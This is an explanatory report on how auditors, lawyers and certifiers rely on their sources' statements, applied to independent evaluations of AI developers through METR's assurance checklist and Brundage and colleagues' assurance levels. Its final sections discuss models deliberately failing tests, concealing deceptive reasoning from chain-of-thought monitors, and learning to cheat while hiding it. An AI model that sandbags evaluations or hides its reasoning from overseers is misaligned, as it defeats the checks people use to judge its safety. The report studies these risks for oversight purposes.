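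This is a fair objection to a rule that firms must search everywhere, but it does little to excuse Rubin and Rudman. Barton had asked the right colleague the right question. The mistake was to treat a guess as a fact when the firm knew that there had been an investigation and that the client had left it off the schedule. An AI evaluator could easily make the same mistake. An engineer who gets a casual message asking "we didn't train on the reasoning, did we?" may reply "don't think so", and two weeks later the answer appears in a safety report as the developer's assertion. The engineer should know what the answer will be used for, and the evaluator should find out whether it came from memory or from the records.

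### What the assurer could easily have checked

In Staff Legal Bulletin No. 19, the SEC's staff also consider it inappropriate for a lawyer to assume "readily ascertainable" facts, even when there is no reason to doubt them. One of their examples is the assumption that the company is not bankrupt, which a lawyer can check by searching court records. They do allow a lawyer to assume that signatures are genuine and that investors will pay for their shares. Checking every signature would take a lot of work for very little benefit, and nobody can check a payment that hasn't happened yet.

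The bulletin also allows some assumptions temporarily. When a company registers shares to sell later, the lawyer's first opinion may include assumptions about the sale. By the time the sale closes, the company has to file a new opinion without them. An assumption that was reasonable at registration can therefore be unacceptable at closing, because by then the lawyer can check it.

The cladding on Grenfell Tower is a much worse example of a failure to check. A fire in this London apartment block killed 72 people in June 2017. The tower's new outer panels were Reynobond 55 PE, a combustible product made by Arconic. They had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), the certifier the construction industry trusted most.

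Arconic sold the panels in a riveted form and folded into shallow trays called "cassettes". Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower’s cladding system were tested* explains that in fire tests the riveted panels earned a B under the European system, while the cassettes burned too violently to receive any grade. Arconic called the cassette result a "rogue result", did no more tests to check, and kept marketing the panels widely as grade B. In 2006, it asked the BBA for a certificate that the panels met Class 0, the British grade it needed for tall buildings. Arconic had obtained that grade for an older version made in the United States and for a more fire-retardant version, but never for the panels it was selling in Britain.

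For nearly a decade, the BBA's certificate stated that the cassettes were safe to use on high-rise buildings. A former BBA project manager later admitted to the public inquiry that the certificate was "materially wrong", as reported in Building's *BBA certificate for Grenfell ACM was based off information on supplier’s website*. The BBA had relied on partial test data and information from Arconic's website, and it renewed the certificate without the project manager having seen the crucial results.

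The inquiry published its final findings in September 2024. The Construction Index's *Grenfell conclusions systematic dishonesty and widespread incompetence* quotes the inquiry's chair as saying that the manufacturers had been systematically dishonest and had deliberately manipulated the testing process. He said their dishonesty was "compounded" by the BBA and another certifier, Local Authority Building Control, neither of which had scrutinised the information it received with enough care, rigour or independence.

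Arconic would have passed the question about being in a position to know, since nobody knew more about its fire tests. But that question is about competence, and the source that knows the most is also best able to leave something out. The question about easy checks should have protected the public. The BBA needed no laboratory to ask for the full report of every fire test on the exact product, in both forms, and to refuse a certificate until it had them. If Arconic had then concealed the cassette test, the BBA would have had a much better excuse.

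A source that chooses which results to hand over can mislead an assurer without saying anything false. An AI evaluator that uses a developer's benchmark scores should therefore ask for all the developer's runs of those benchmarks, including any the developer considers faulty. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol relied partly on scores that OpenAI had shared, so a reader has good reason to ask whether OpenAI had others.

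The people who held the BBA's certificates didn't ask either. Heath's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* reports that contractors and building control officers said they had trusted the products because of the certificates. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* says that such certificates had become "a powerful marketing tool" by the time of the refurbishment.

### When one assurer relies on another

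American auditors have instructions for a similar position. A company may sell a bundle of loans to a separate entity and want to remove them from its accounts. It can do so only if its creditors could not get at the loans even if it went bankrupt, which is mostly a legal question. The auditor therefore usually needs a lawyer's letter. An interpretation from 2001, in the PCAOB's *Using the Work of a Specialist*, explains when the letter is persuasive evidence. (The PCAOB, or Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, oversees the auditors of American public companies.)

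The auditor must consider whether the lawyer has relevant experience, understand the lawyer's assumptions, and "make appropriate tests" of any information from management that the lawyer relied on. If the lawyer assumed that the buyer paid a fair price, for instance, the auditor looks for evidence of the payment. When the buyer is the company's wholly owned subsidiary, changes in the subsidiary's capital accounts, together with anything else it paid, are generally enough. The auditor may need more evidence for other buyers. This instruction remains in the current edition, the PCAOB's *Auditing Interpretations of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024.

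The instruction exists because management's statement about the price is no better supported when a lawyer repeats it. The auditor can rely on the lawyer's legal reasoning, but the information about the price still comes from management. Similarly, a regulator that cites an evaluator on how a developer trained its model may only be citing the developer indirectly. If neither the evaluator nor the regulator has verified the developer's statement, their repeating it adds no evidence.

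The PCAOB also lists phrases that make a letter unpersuasive for this purpose, including "based upon limited facts", "more likely than not" and "the transfer *should* be considered a sale". The SEC's staff accept "should" and "more likely than not" in tax opinions when the law is uncertain, provided the lawyer explains the doubt. Those phrases aren't enough for the loan transfer because the accounting rule demands reasonable assurance that creditors can't reach the loans, and a lawyer who thinks this only more likely than not hasn't provided it. A holder should likewise decide how sure they need to be before reading how sure the assurer was.

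A letter is also unacceptable if the lawyer lets the auditor "use but not rely on" it. If an assurer won't let a reader depend on its conclusion, the reader should ask why the source is showing it to them. If the company repeats the same kind of sale later, the auditor must consider whether the old letter needs an update. The same problem arises when a developer cites an evaluation of last spring's model in support of this autumn's model.

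### Two statements from an AI developer

Suppose a developer tells an evaluator, "This is the final checkpoint." A *checkpoint* is a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training, and the evaluator needs to know that it is testing the copy the public will get. The people who manage the release should know whether it is. Theirs is a factual claim, which can be true or false on a particular day, and not a judgment about whether the model is safe. The evaluator has no particular reason to doubt it unless the developer has been changing its mind about the release or the model's behaviour shifts during testing. There may also be no easy way to check the claim before the release, because the public version doesn't exist yet.

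The evaluator is entitled to rely on the developer's account, at least at first. After the release, the evaluator can run a sample of the same tasks on the public model and see whether the results are similar. This might take about a day, and it would catch an obviously different model, though not a small change. An evaluator who still writes "we assume we tested the final version" three months later could easily have checked. A second look is worthwhile because something else can spoil the results even when the model is the right one, as shown by the bug that OpenAI reported to METR the day after confirming the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

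An evaluator is clearly not entitled to rely on a developer's statement that "there is no reason to think the evaluation is misleading." The evaluator is supposed to work out whether that is true, using facts about the model's training and how well the tests brought out the model's abilities, so it would be assuming the answer if it used the developer's statement as a premise.

It is also unclear who could know this. "No reason" covers everything that anyone at the company has seen, and probably no single employee has seen it all. An employee might sincerely believe the claim even though a colleague's unpublished experiment suggests the opposite. Barton's firm was in roughly this position when it wrote that nothing had come to its attention.

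The evaluator can fix the statement by breaking it into specific factual questions. Did any stage of training reward or punish the model for the content of its reasoning? What did the developer's own staff score on the same tasks, and with what tools? Who ran the internal tests, and did anyone ask each of them whether any result conflicted with the evaluator's? A knowledgeable person can answer each of these questions, and the evaluator could later discover if that person lied.

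OpenAI said of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's core results. This is better than the invented statement because it is at least a claim about what OpenAI knew, but its value still depends on how many people OpenAI asked.

Broad questions of this kind are still worth asking, because a developer that has contrary evidence must then disclose it, lie or refuse to answer. The evaluator would learn a lot from a refusal, but a reassuring reply should add very little to the evaluator's conclusion.

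### Lawyers have a settled custom and AI evaluators do not

A serious objection to borrowing any of this is that lawyers' rules about reliance depend on a custom that the people on both sides of a deal already know. Cohen, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Amicus Curiae Brief*, a submission to the Delaware Supreme Court by leaders of the main opinion-practice groups, note that American lawyers have given such opinions for more than a century. The first were for bonds that paid for railroads. TriBar didn't set out the customary practice in a report until 1979. The Statement, published in 2019, then won approval from many bar groups across the country, according to the California Lawyers Association's *A Message from the Opinions Committee*.

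Custom limits how much work a lawyer has to do. At a panel reported by Business Law Today, the lawyer Steven Weise said, "Customary diligence is a floor, but it is also a ceiling." A recipient can't reasonably expect more work than custom calls for, and custom reflects what the work costs. Custom also differs between countries. Canadian lawyers, for example, don't give the opinion that a company is in "good standing", which is routine in the United States. If American rules can't simply be applied in Canada, the objection goes, they can hardly be applied to a field whose first evaluations date from about 2023.

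The objection is right about part of the borrowing. Nobody can yet say how many hours an AI evaluator should spend on a developer's training records, or what the phrase "no direct training pressure" conventionally covers. A reader therefore can't accuse an evaluator of falling short of professional custom, because there isn't one. This is most a problem for the question about easy checks, because people will disagree about what is easy.

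The other three questions depend much less on professional custom. In any profession, an employee who wasn't involved in training is a poor source on it, a conclusion can't be evidence for itself, and it is a mistake to ignore evidence that a statement is false.

The lack of a custom is also a reason for readers to be stricter. Cohen and colleagues discuss a dispute over Boardwalk Pipeline Partners, whose general partner could buy out the other investors if it first obtained a suitable legal opinion. Delaware's Court of Chancery found in 2021 that the law firm had knowingly made unrealistic assumptions to reach the result its client's side wanted. For instance, it assumed that certain regulatory proposals were final enough to count, when everyone involved knew they weren't. The court held that the firm had not given the opinion in good faith, though it would have forgiven one or two stretched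 assumptions. The state's Supreme Court ruled for the general partner in 2022 on other grounds and did not overturn that finding.

Cohen and colleagues argue that assumptions do little harm in an ordinary deal, because the recipient has its own lawyer and can reject the letter. The Boardwalk investors had no say in the opinion and couldn't refuse it. In such cases, the brief argues, assumptions that change an opinion's meaning may make it unfair even if the lawyer discloses them. The public is in a similar position with an AI evaluation. It didn't negotiate the terms, has no expert of its own, and will be affected by the model even if it rejects the assumptions.

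Evaluators are now establishing their standard practice through what they accept from developers and what readers don't challenge. If they routinely accept a company's one-line answer about training without asking who gave it, a later evaluator will be able to say, correctly, that this is standard practice.

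## Grading how much was checked

A company can truthfully tell its bank that an accountant has been through its figures, whether the accountant spent an afternoon on them or four months. Accountants therefore offer a few standard grades of work, each with its own procedures and prescribed wording, so that readers can tell a brief check from a thorough one. AI evaluators have no standard grades in general use, although Brundage and colleagues have proposed some. The accountants' grades are worth learning first because someone who receives an assurance, of almost any kind, can use them to classify it.

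### Four grades of accountants' work

The lowest grade is a *compilation*, in which the accountant arranges the company's own records and explanations into accounts. Under the International Federation of Accountants' *International Standard on Related Services 4410 (Revised), Compilation Engagements*, the accountant doesn't have to verify this information and must not express an opinion or conclusion on it. The accountant must still read the finished accounts, ask for corrections to anything that looks wrong, and withdraw if management insists on leaving in something misleading. These steps catch some mistakes but would miss a consistent lie. An AI evaluator that puts a developer's own test scores in a table under its own name has done roughly a compilation.

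For *agreed-upon procedures*, the accountant and the client, sometimes with the report's readers, decide exactly what the accountant will do. The accountant then does it and reports the facts, such as "We compared 25 invoices with the bank's payment records, and 24 matched." The accountant gives no conclusion, so the reader has to decide whether 24 out of 25 is good enough. The evidence on what was checked may be excellent, but the client helped choose what to check. The same limits apply when an outside laboratory runs three tests of the developer's choosing and publishes the scores.

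Only the two higher grades count as assurance. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) defines both. It is a standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results, such as a company's carbon emissions or, in principle, a developer's account of how it trained a model. It was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards that accountants use in much of the world. At both grades, the accountant is responsible for choosing the procedures.

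For *limited assurance*, the accountant works out where errors are likely, then relies heavily on asking questions and comparing figures. If sales rose by a fifth, for example, the accountant might check whether the cost of materials rose too. If it didn't, a sensible explanation from the finance department may be enough. The accountant tests fewer items than in a full audit and may get little evidence from outside the company, but has to investigate further if something suggests a serious error. The conclusion is worded negatively, saying that, based on this work, nothing has come to the accountant's attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong.

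For *reasonable assurance*, the grade of an ordinary audit, the accountant must reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. The accountant assesses how the statement could be wrong, learns which internal controls are supposed to prevent that, and confirms, not just by asking staff, that the company uses them. An accountant who plans to rely on a control must also test whether it works. The accountant then gives a positive conclusion that the statement is correct in all material respects. This conclusion still isn't certain, because accountants test samples, controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

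The developer in the invented case stated that it never rewarded or punished its model for the content of its reasoning. An accountant giving limited assurance on that statement might interview the head of training, read the design documents and compare them with the developer's published papers. For reasonable assurance, the accountant would also want to read the code that computed the rewards, compare it with the logs for a sample of training runs, and test the controls that stop engineers from changing it without approval. Because a hurried reader could find the two conclusions equally reassuring, the IAASB requires a limited assurance report to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given.

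Limited assurance is also a wide category. At the low end, it only has to raise readers' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential", and at the high end it falls just short of reasonable assurance. Readers can therefore learn very little from the label alone. The accountant has to summarise the work done, and readers should check that summary to see whether the work consisted of a few phone calls or several weeks of examining records.

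Neither grade corresponds to a percentage. The IAASB divides the risk of a wrong conclusion into the risks that an error arises, that the source's own controls miss it, and that the accountant's procedures miss it too. Extra work by the accountant reduces only the last. The same three weeks of checking therefore leave more doubt about a careless developer than about a careful one, which a holder can easily forget when comparing two reports with the same label.

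### Which evidence counts for more

Auditors rank evidence largely by how much control the source had over it. Under International Standard on Auditing 500, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from an independent outsider, if the auditor obtained it directly, and if it is in writing. That gives a rough order:

1. What the auditor inspects or tests directly, and what an outsider such as a bank confirms straight to the auditor.
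2. Documents that the source hands over, with originals above copies.
3. What the source's staff say when the auditor asks them.

An AI evaluator's own test runs belong at the top of the list, as does a cloud company's confirmation of how much computing power the developer rented, if the company sent it directly to the evaluator. Training logs from the developer belong in the middle, and a call with an engineer belongs at the bottom. This order is only a rule of thumb. An engineer who answers detailed questions for two hours may be more informative than a one-page log, and an inspection may be less informative if the developer knows about it in advance and can prepare.

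International Standard on Auditing 580, which national standard-setters have adopted with small changes, limits how much an auditor can rely on a company's signed written statements. *ISA (NZ) 580 Written Representations* (2011), the version issued by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB), treats these statements as necessary but states that they "do not provide sufficient appropriate audit evidence on their own". Nor may the auditor do less checking because management has provided reliable statements.

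One reason to require written statements from management, even though they can't prove anything, is that the auditor can't establish from records alone that management has handed over everything relevant. A request for a written answer may also make managers think harder than a casual question would, and any change they make to the wording can alert the auditor to a problem.

Sometimes there is hardly any evidence beyond management's own statement. The value of an investment may depend on whether management intends to keep it, and the auditor may have no way to find out without asking. The answer still isn't enough on its own, but the auditor can also consider whether management has carried out its stated intentions in the past, why it chose this course, and whether it is able to follow it. An AI evaluator could do the same when a developer promises that a human will always review what the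 model does to the developer's security systems. The evaluator could check whether the developer kept its last three promises of this kind and whether it employs enough reviewers to keep this one.

If management refuses to give a statement the auditor has requested, the auditor must discuss the refusal with management, reconsider management's integrity, and decide how far the refusal undermines its other statements and the evidence in general. The auditor must then take appropriate action, which can include changing the opinion. Two core statements have a fixed consequence under *ISA (UK and Ireland) 580* (2009), from Britain's Financial Reporting Council. Management must confirm that it has met its responsibility for preparing the accounts, and that it has given the auditor all the agreed information and recorded every transaction. If it doesn't confirm both, or if the auditor doubts its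 integrity too seriously to rely on the confirmations, the auditor must *disclaim* an opinion, which means formally stating that they can't give one.

New Zealand requires "those charged with governance", normally the board, to sign these core statements. The British text requires management to sign them but adds that the board should give any statement critical to the audit. Either practice would be better than an unsigned answer to an AI evaluator's questionnaire.

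The usual AI evaluation relies on the developer's unverified assertions in a way these rules would not allow an auditor to. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, depended on such assertions from OpenAI. An auditor with only management's word for a fact that mattered would have to look for other evidence and, if there was none, qualify the conclusion or give none. A holder therefore shouldn't treat METR's report as equivalent to a clean audit report with some extra candour.

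### How a grade can look higher than it is

The label on an assurance describes what the assurer was supposed to do. Wirecard, a German payments company, had years of clean audit opinions from EY, all at the reasonable assurance grade. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of the cash it had reported probably didn't exist. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two banks in the Philippines, but both banks denied having Wirecard as a client.

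The Financial Times reported that month that EY had failed for three years to ask a bank in Singapore directly about large sums Wirecard claimed to hold there, and had relied instead on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. EY blamed an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world, and there clearly was one. But auditors confirm bank balances directly because a company that invents money will also invent the paperwork. A screenshot of a bank balance belongs in the middle of the ranking if the client supplied it, even though it looks like evidence from the bank. When a holder reads that an AI evaluator "reviewed training logs", the equivalent questions are who extracted the logs and whether the evaluator could have opened others.

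A certificate can also mislead when the assurer worked properly but didn't examine what readers care about. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. The German firm TÜV Rheinland had certified PIP's quality system under European law, which allowed PIP to put the CE mark on its implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment, but never examined the implants or PIP's business records. PIP's founder later admitted to hiding the fraud from the inspectors.

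Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017 that a certifier in TÜV Rheinland's position had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the devices or examine the manufacturer's records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to carry out its duties. The Court left the conditions for liability to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany.

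The French courts eventually reached a different result. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, France's highest civil court overturned that judgment in 2018, and the Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in May 2021. Part of the case against the firm was that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, which anyone comparing its purchase records with its output could have seen.

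TÜV Rheinland had certified a system for making implants, but patients understandably took the CE mark to mean that someone had checked the implants themselves. The EU has since narrowed this gap with its 2017 regulation on medical devices, which requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years. The holder of an AI assurance can often find the same gap by underlining the noun that the assurer's verb applies to. In "We assessed the developer's process for testing models", that noun is "process", not "models".

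### Certificates that AI companies already have

Many AI companies advertise a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or both. Either can be genuine without showing that any model is safe.

SOC 2 reports, which cover matters such as security and privacy, come in two types. Suppose a developer has a rule that it removes departing employees' access to its systems within a day. For a Type I report, the accountant reads the rule and checks that the company had a suitable procedure in place on, say, 30 June. For a Type II report, the accountant might also take the list of people who left between January and June, pick 25, and check when each lost access. Type II is much better evidence, because plenty of companies have good rules that they ignore. The accountant still needs some reason to think the list of leavers is complete.

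Neither type involves testing what a model does. A developer could have flawless access controls and still have a model that gives detailed help with weapons. The report does support one premise that matters to safety, that outsiders haven't stolen or altered the model, but only if the accountant examined the right systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company may protect its public service well while leaving its training systems or stored model weights exposed. They add that at least two leading AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen. The holder should check whether the report covers the systems where the developer trains and stores its models.

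ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To certify a company, an auditor reads its policies, interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses those risks, audits itself and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a visit each year. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells this kind of work, classes the standard as "high-level AI governance". A company with such a system probably misses fewer risks than one without. But the certificate has the same limit as PIP's. The certifier establishes that the company has a process for deciding whether a model is safe, and the company could follow that process faithfully and still decide wrongly.

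The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, is also working with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to pilot a certification for AI systems and agents themselves. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* covers a problem that could also affect the new certification.

Speed is a problem. Software companies now help clients prepare for SOC 2 by collecting evidence and drafting documents, and some promise very fast results. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), a former client of one such company, Delve, anonymously accused it in the spring of 2026 of generating fake compliance reports and using supposedly American auditors that were fronts for foreign certification mills. The start-up programme Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory.

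Delve's founders deny the allegations and call them a coordinated smear campaign. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* states that the company issues no reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the opinions, and that customers may choose their own auditor. It describes Delve's pre-filled board minutes and policies as templates for customers to correct and complete. Infinity Compliance quotes one founder as later promising a new auditor network and free re-audits for every customer. The AICPA says in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor.

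The allegations remain unproven, but a reader can learn from the dispute without settling them. By Delve's own account, auditors review evidence on a dashboard that Delve provides, and Delve supplies a draft report that the customer can edit before the auditors test the controls. That arrangement can be honest, but the reader needs to know whether the auditor checked anything beyond the dashboard, such as whether a board meeting recorded in the minutes took place.

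### Four levels for AI developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of *frontier* developers, those whose systems are within about a year of the best in existence. At each higher level, the auditor gets more access, stays longer and accepts less on trust.

An AAL-1 audit covers one system and usually takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditor tests several versions through an interface, reads the chain of thought, and can switch off some of the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The auditor also gets written statements from the developer, including statements about training, and takes them "largely at face value". Such an audit can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary tests bring out and glaring gaps between a developer's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment. The proposal calls this level "limited assurance",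 and its sample conclusion is worded in the negative, as accountants' are: the auditor found no evidence of a certain ability. The name overstates how much is checked, since an accountant giving limited assurance has to weigh every important statement against the other evidence.

AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months at least. The auditor sees parts of the model's inner workings, samples of the training logs and records of how the developer used its computing power. It also interviews staff from several departments, repeats some of the developer's tests to confirm the reported results, and compares the model under audit with the one the public is using. The conclusion rests mainly on this direct evidence, and the auditor uses the developer's documents to decide where to look. The audit can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked test results. But the auditor assumes that the samples are representative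 and that the developer isn't actively deceiving it, so a secret training run would probably go unnoticed.

AAL-3, "high assurance", is closer to permanent supervision. A lead auditor stays for several years, with full access to every model and the authority to examine any system or decision. Automated tools watch for changes in the models and for training that the developer hasn't disclosed. Someone other than the developer has to pay. According to the proposal, this should catch most concealment, though not by a developer skilled enough to corrupt the monitoring itself, and a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes were very high.

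AAL-4, "very high assurance", is for that party. Several audit teams with no shared dependencies work continuously, inspect buildings at short notice and test hardware for tampering. Logs are built so that any alteration shows, and insiders can earn bounties for reporting hidden computing power. These checks should catch every evasion method except those nobody had thought of. The level is modeled on arms control, and one suggested use is verifying an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

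Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. One possible definition of a leading company is one that, within the past year, released a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. In January 2026 they thought auditors could perform AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year, and could reach AAL-3 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Their cost estimates, which are very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

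AAL-2, the level recommended for the leading companies, assumes that they are honest, even though they face the strongest commercial pressure and build the most dangerous systems. The proposal recommends it despite this because the higher levels don't exist yet. A government that receives an AAL-2 report should understand that nobody has tried very hard to rule out deception.

### One question for every grade

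These documents are easier to compare if the holder asks which of the premises needed for the conclusion still depend on the source's word. In the invented case, the conclusion that the model was safe to release required four premises: the test results were accurate, the training history was as described, the tested model was the one released, and the developer had withheld nothing important.

The table applies the question to those four premises, assuming the holder has only the document named. It shows the accountants' grades as they would look if an accountant had examined the developer's statements on all four premises. The order runs roughly from most to least dependent on the developer, and is a judgment no standard-setter has endorsed.

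| Document | What the assurer examined | What still depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | How the developer's results are presented | All four premises |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the company manages AI risks | All four |
| SOC 2 Type I | Design of security controls on one date | All four |
| SOC 2 Type II | A sample of those controls at work over a period | All four, with some support for the released model's identity if the controls cover changes to models |
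| Agreed-upon procedures | Whatever the parties listed | Everything not on the list |
| Limited assurance | Answers, trends and a few records | All four, if the developer lied consistently; less if it made a mistake |
| AAL-1 | The model's behaviour, and some documents | Training history, identity of the released model, and completeness |
| AAL-2 | The model, sampled logs, staff, and the released version | Completeness, and any training outside the samples |
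| Reasonable assurance | Tested controls, records and outside confirmation | Part of completeness, and whatever a skilful forgery could hide |
| AAL-3 | Almost everything, continuously | Whether the monitoring records are genuine |
| AAL-4 | Everything, including the hardware | None, if it works as designed |

One weakness of the scale is that it ranks whole documents, but one document can contain different grades of work. The IAASB allows an accountant to give reasonable assurance on one aspect of a subject and limited assurance on another. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR combines its own measurements with statements it took on trust, so no single row describes the report. A holder who has made a table of premises should grade each premise separately and use the overall label only as a first guess.

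People also confuse the depth of a check with its breadth. A SOC 2 report formally gives reasonable assurance, and it sits near the top of the table only because the table is about model safety. For the claim that the company controls access to its customers' data, a Type II report would move far down, among the most independent documents. Agreed-upon procedures can also give better evidence on one narrow point than a year of general auditing. Brundage and colleagues describe the opposite danger, in which an auditor is right about the system it examined but wrong about the company because nobody showed it the riskiest model, which was internal.

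A more basic difficulty is that accountants measure a statement against agreed criteria. They have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, but nothing comparable for what counts as a safe model. The IAASB requires suitable criteria for any assurance, and criteria too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance. An accountant could therefore give reasonable assurance that a developer never trained on its model's reasoning, but probably not that the model is safe. More access wouldn't solve this, because even an AAL-3 auditor with every log and weight could miss a danger that current science doesn't know how to test for.

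Finally, the accountants' best evidence often comes from an outsider with its own records, such as a bank. Few outsiders hold independent records of how a developer trained a model. A cloud company may know how much computing power the developer used, and a data supplier may know what it sold, but neither can confirm what the developer rewarded the model for. The upper AALs therefore depend heavily on tamper-evident logs, which are an attempt to create the kind of independent record a bank already has.

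### Do levels encourage box-ticking?

Once a customer or regulator asks for a level, a developer has a reason to reach it as cheaply as possible, and auditors have a reason to help. More developers then get the label, with less checking behind it. SOC 2 offers some evidence for this objection. The Journal of Accountancy reports a risk that some firms produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients. Carl Mayes of the AICPA says some firms "are leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". Two companies with different systems face different risks, so identical testing suggests that the accountant didn't consider either company's risks. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn against auditing that turns into a "checkbox exercise".

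Abolishing the levels would make things worse, though the objection is a good reason not to trust labels. Without levels, a developer could describe both three weeks of testing through an interface and a year of full access as "independently audited". An assurer who states a level at least commits to something others can check. The AICPA can call identical SOC 2 engagements "nonconforming" only because it can judge them against a standard.

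A system of levels needs someone to check the auditors. In May 2026, the AICPA told the accountants who review other firms' work that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough. If a firm finishes its engagements implausibly fast, the reviewer may pull about five of them, from different partners, and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's. Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise AI auditors in a similar way, with the power to withdraw a bad auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own tests and not merely confirm the developer's, which makes it harder for a developer to prepare for the tests.

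Supervision of this kind is better at catching lazy assurers than deceived ones, since a reviewer who reads only the auditor's files sees the same forged bank statement the auditor saw. It also takes time to build, and AI evaluation doesn't have it yet. Until it does, a holder can use the reviewers' method. Most AI evaluators publish their reports, so a holder can take an hour to compare two reports on different developers and check whether anything differs besides the names and scores.

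## How AI evaluators test developers' statements and what they have found

METR first used its assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it asks a developer to confirm, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), it concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be failing tests on purpose, based partly on an AI review of the model's reasoning. METR couldn't tell by reading more of the reasoning whether OpenAI had trained the model to keep signs of bad behavior out of it, so it had to ask OpenAI.

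The exact questions to OpenAI are still secret. However, METR printed the similar checklist it sent to Anthropic soon afterwards in an appendix to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It has ten assumptions, and for each one Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain why. Most of them concern facts that an evaluator can't discover by running more tests through an interface:

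| What METR wanted to assume | Why outside tests can't settle it |
|---|---|
| Nobody trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability | The model would fail just as a weaker model would |
| The model doesn't do enough computation between one written word and the next to think through something complex, such as failing a test on purpose | The evaluator sees only the words |
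| Nobody penalised the model for reasoning about deception, cheating or other bad behaviour, or trained its reasoning to win human approval | Harmless and deceptive models can write equally clean reasoning |
| No version of the model tried to mislead an evaluation at any stage of training, and monitoring that should have detected this was running | The evaluator gets the finished model, not the earlier copies |
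| METR's access was good enough to match the best performance seen inside the company | The evaluator doesn't know what that performance was |
| The model has no surprising features METR hasn't heard about, such as notes shared between many copies | The evaluator can only try what it knows about |

METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the completed checklist. This takes almost no effort and could be quite effective, because the employees who did the training could recognize a false answer about it.

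OpenAI's answers reassured METR about its GPT-5 results, and METR accepted the later answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max without verifying them. Between those two evaluations, METR tried to test Anthropic's statements more thoroughly.

### "Negligible" training pressure

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. One of the report's three main claims was that Claude Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. At Anthropic's request, METR reviewed the report over about ten weeks. METR saw an unredacted draft, a review by another team inside Anthropic, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour.

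After reading Anthropic's answers to the checklist, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. If a company has settled on a misleading story, a well-informed employee who doesn't know the story may contradict it. Anthropic advertised for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it finished the review, METR had managed to interview one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistency between this employee's beliefs and the company's answers.

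One interview is very little evidence. It also mainly tests for deception, since an employee who shares the company's honest mistake will repeat it. Interviews conflict with METR's other idea, because an employee who has read the completed checklist can no longer be questioned blind. An evaluator who wants both checks should do the interviews first.

METR's requests for more detail achieved more. In the checklist, Anthropic had indicated that it put a negligible amount of training pressure on the chain of thought (CoT). When METR asked about the extent of the pressure, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, attributes the episode to unclear priorities, since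 Anthropic apparently hadn't decided whether it wanted to avoid this kind of training. If that is right, the person who answered the checklist may have had no record of the training pressure to consult.

The correction affected METR's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that a model with bad intentions would have given some sign of them in its reasoning. METR replied that a model could learn in training not to write down such signs, especially under the pressure Anthropic had now acknowledged. It added that Anthropic had trained Opus 4 against cheating whenever it caught the model doing so, which might have taught the model to cheat while being careful about revealing it. Given the pressure on the reasoning, METR thought Anthropic should take this possibility more seriously, and it became slightly less confident in the report's conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was low, mostly because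 Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to do much damage.

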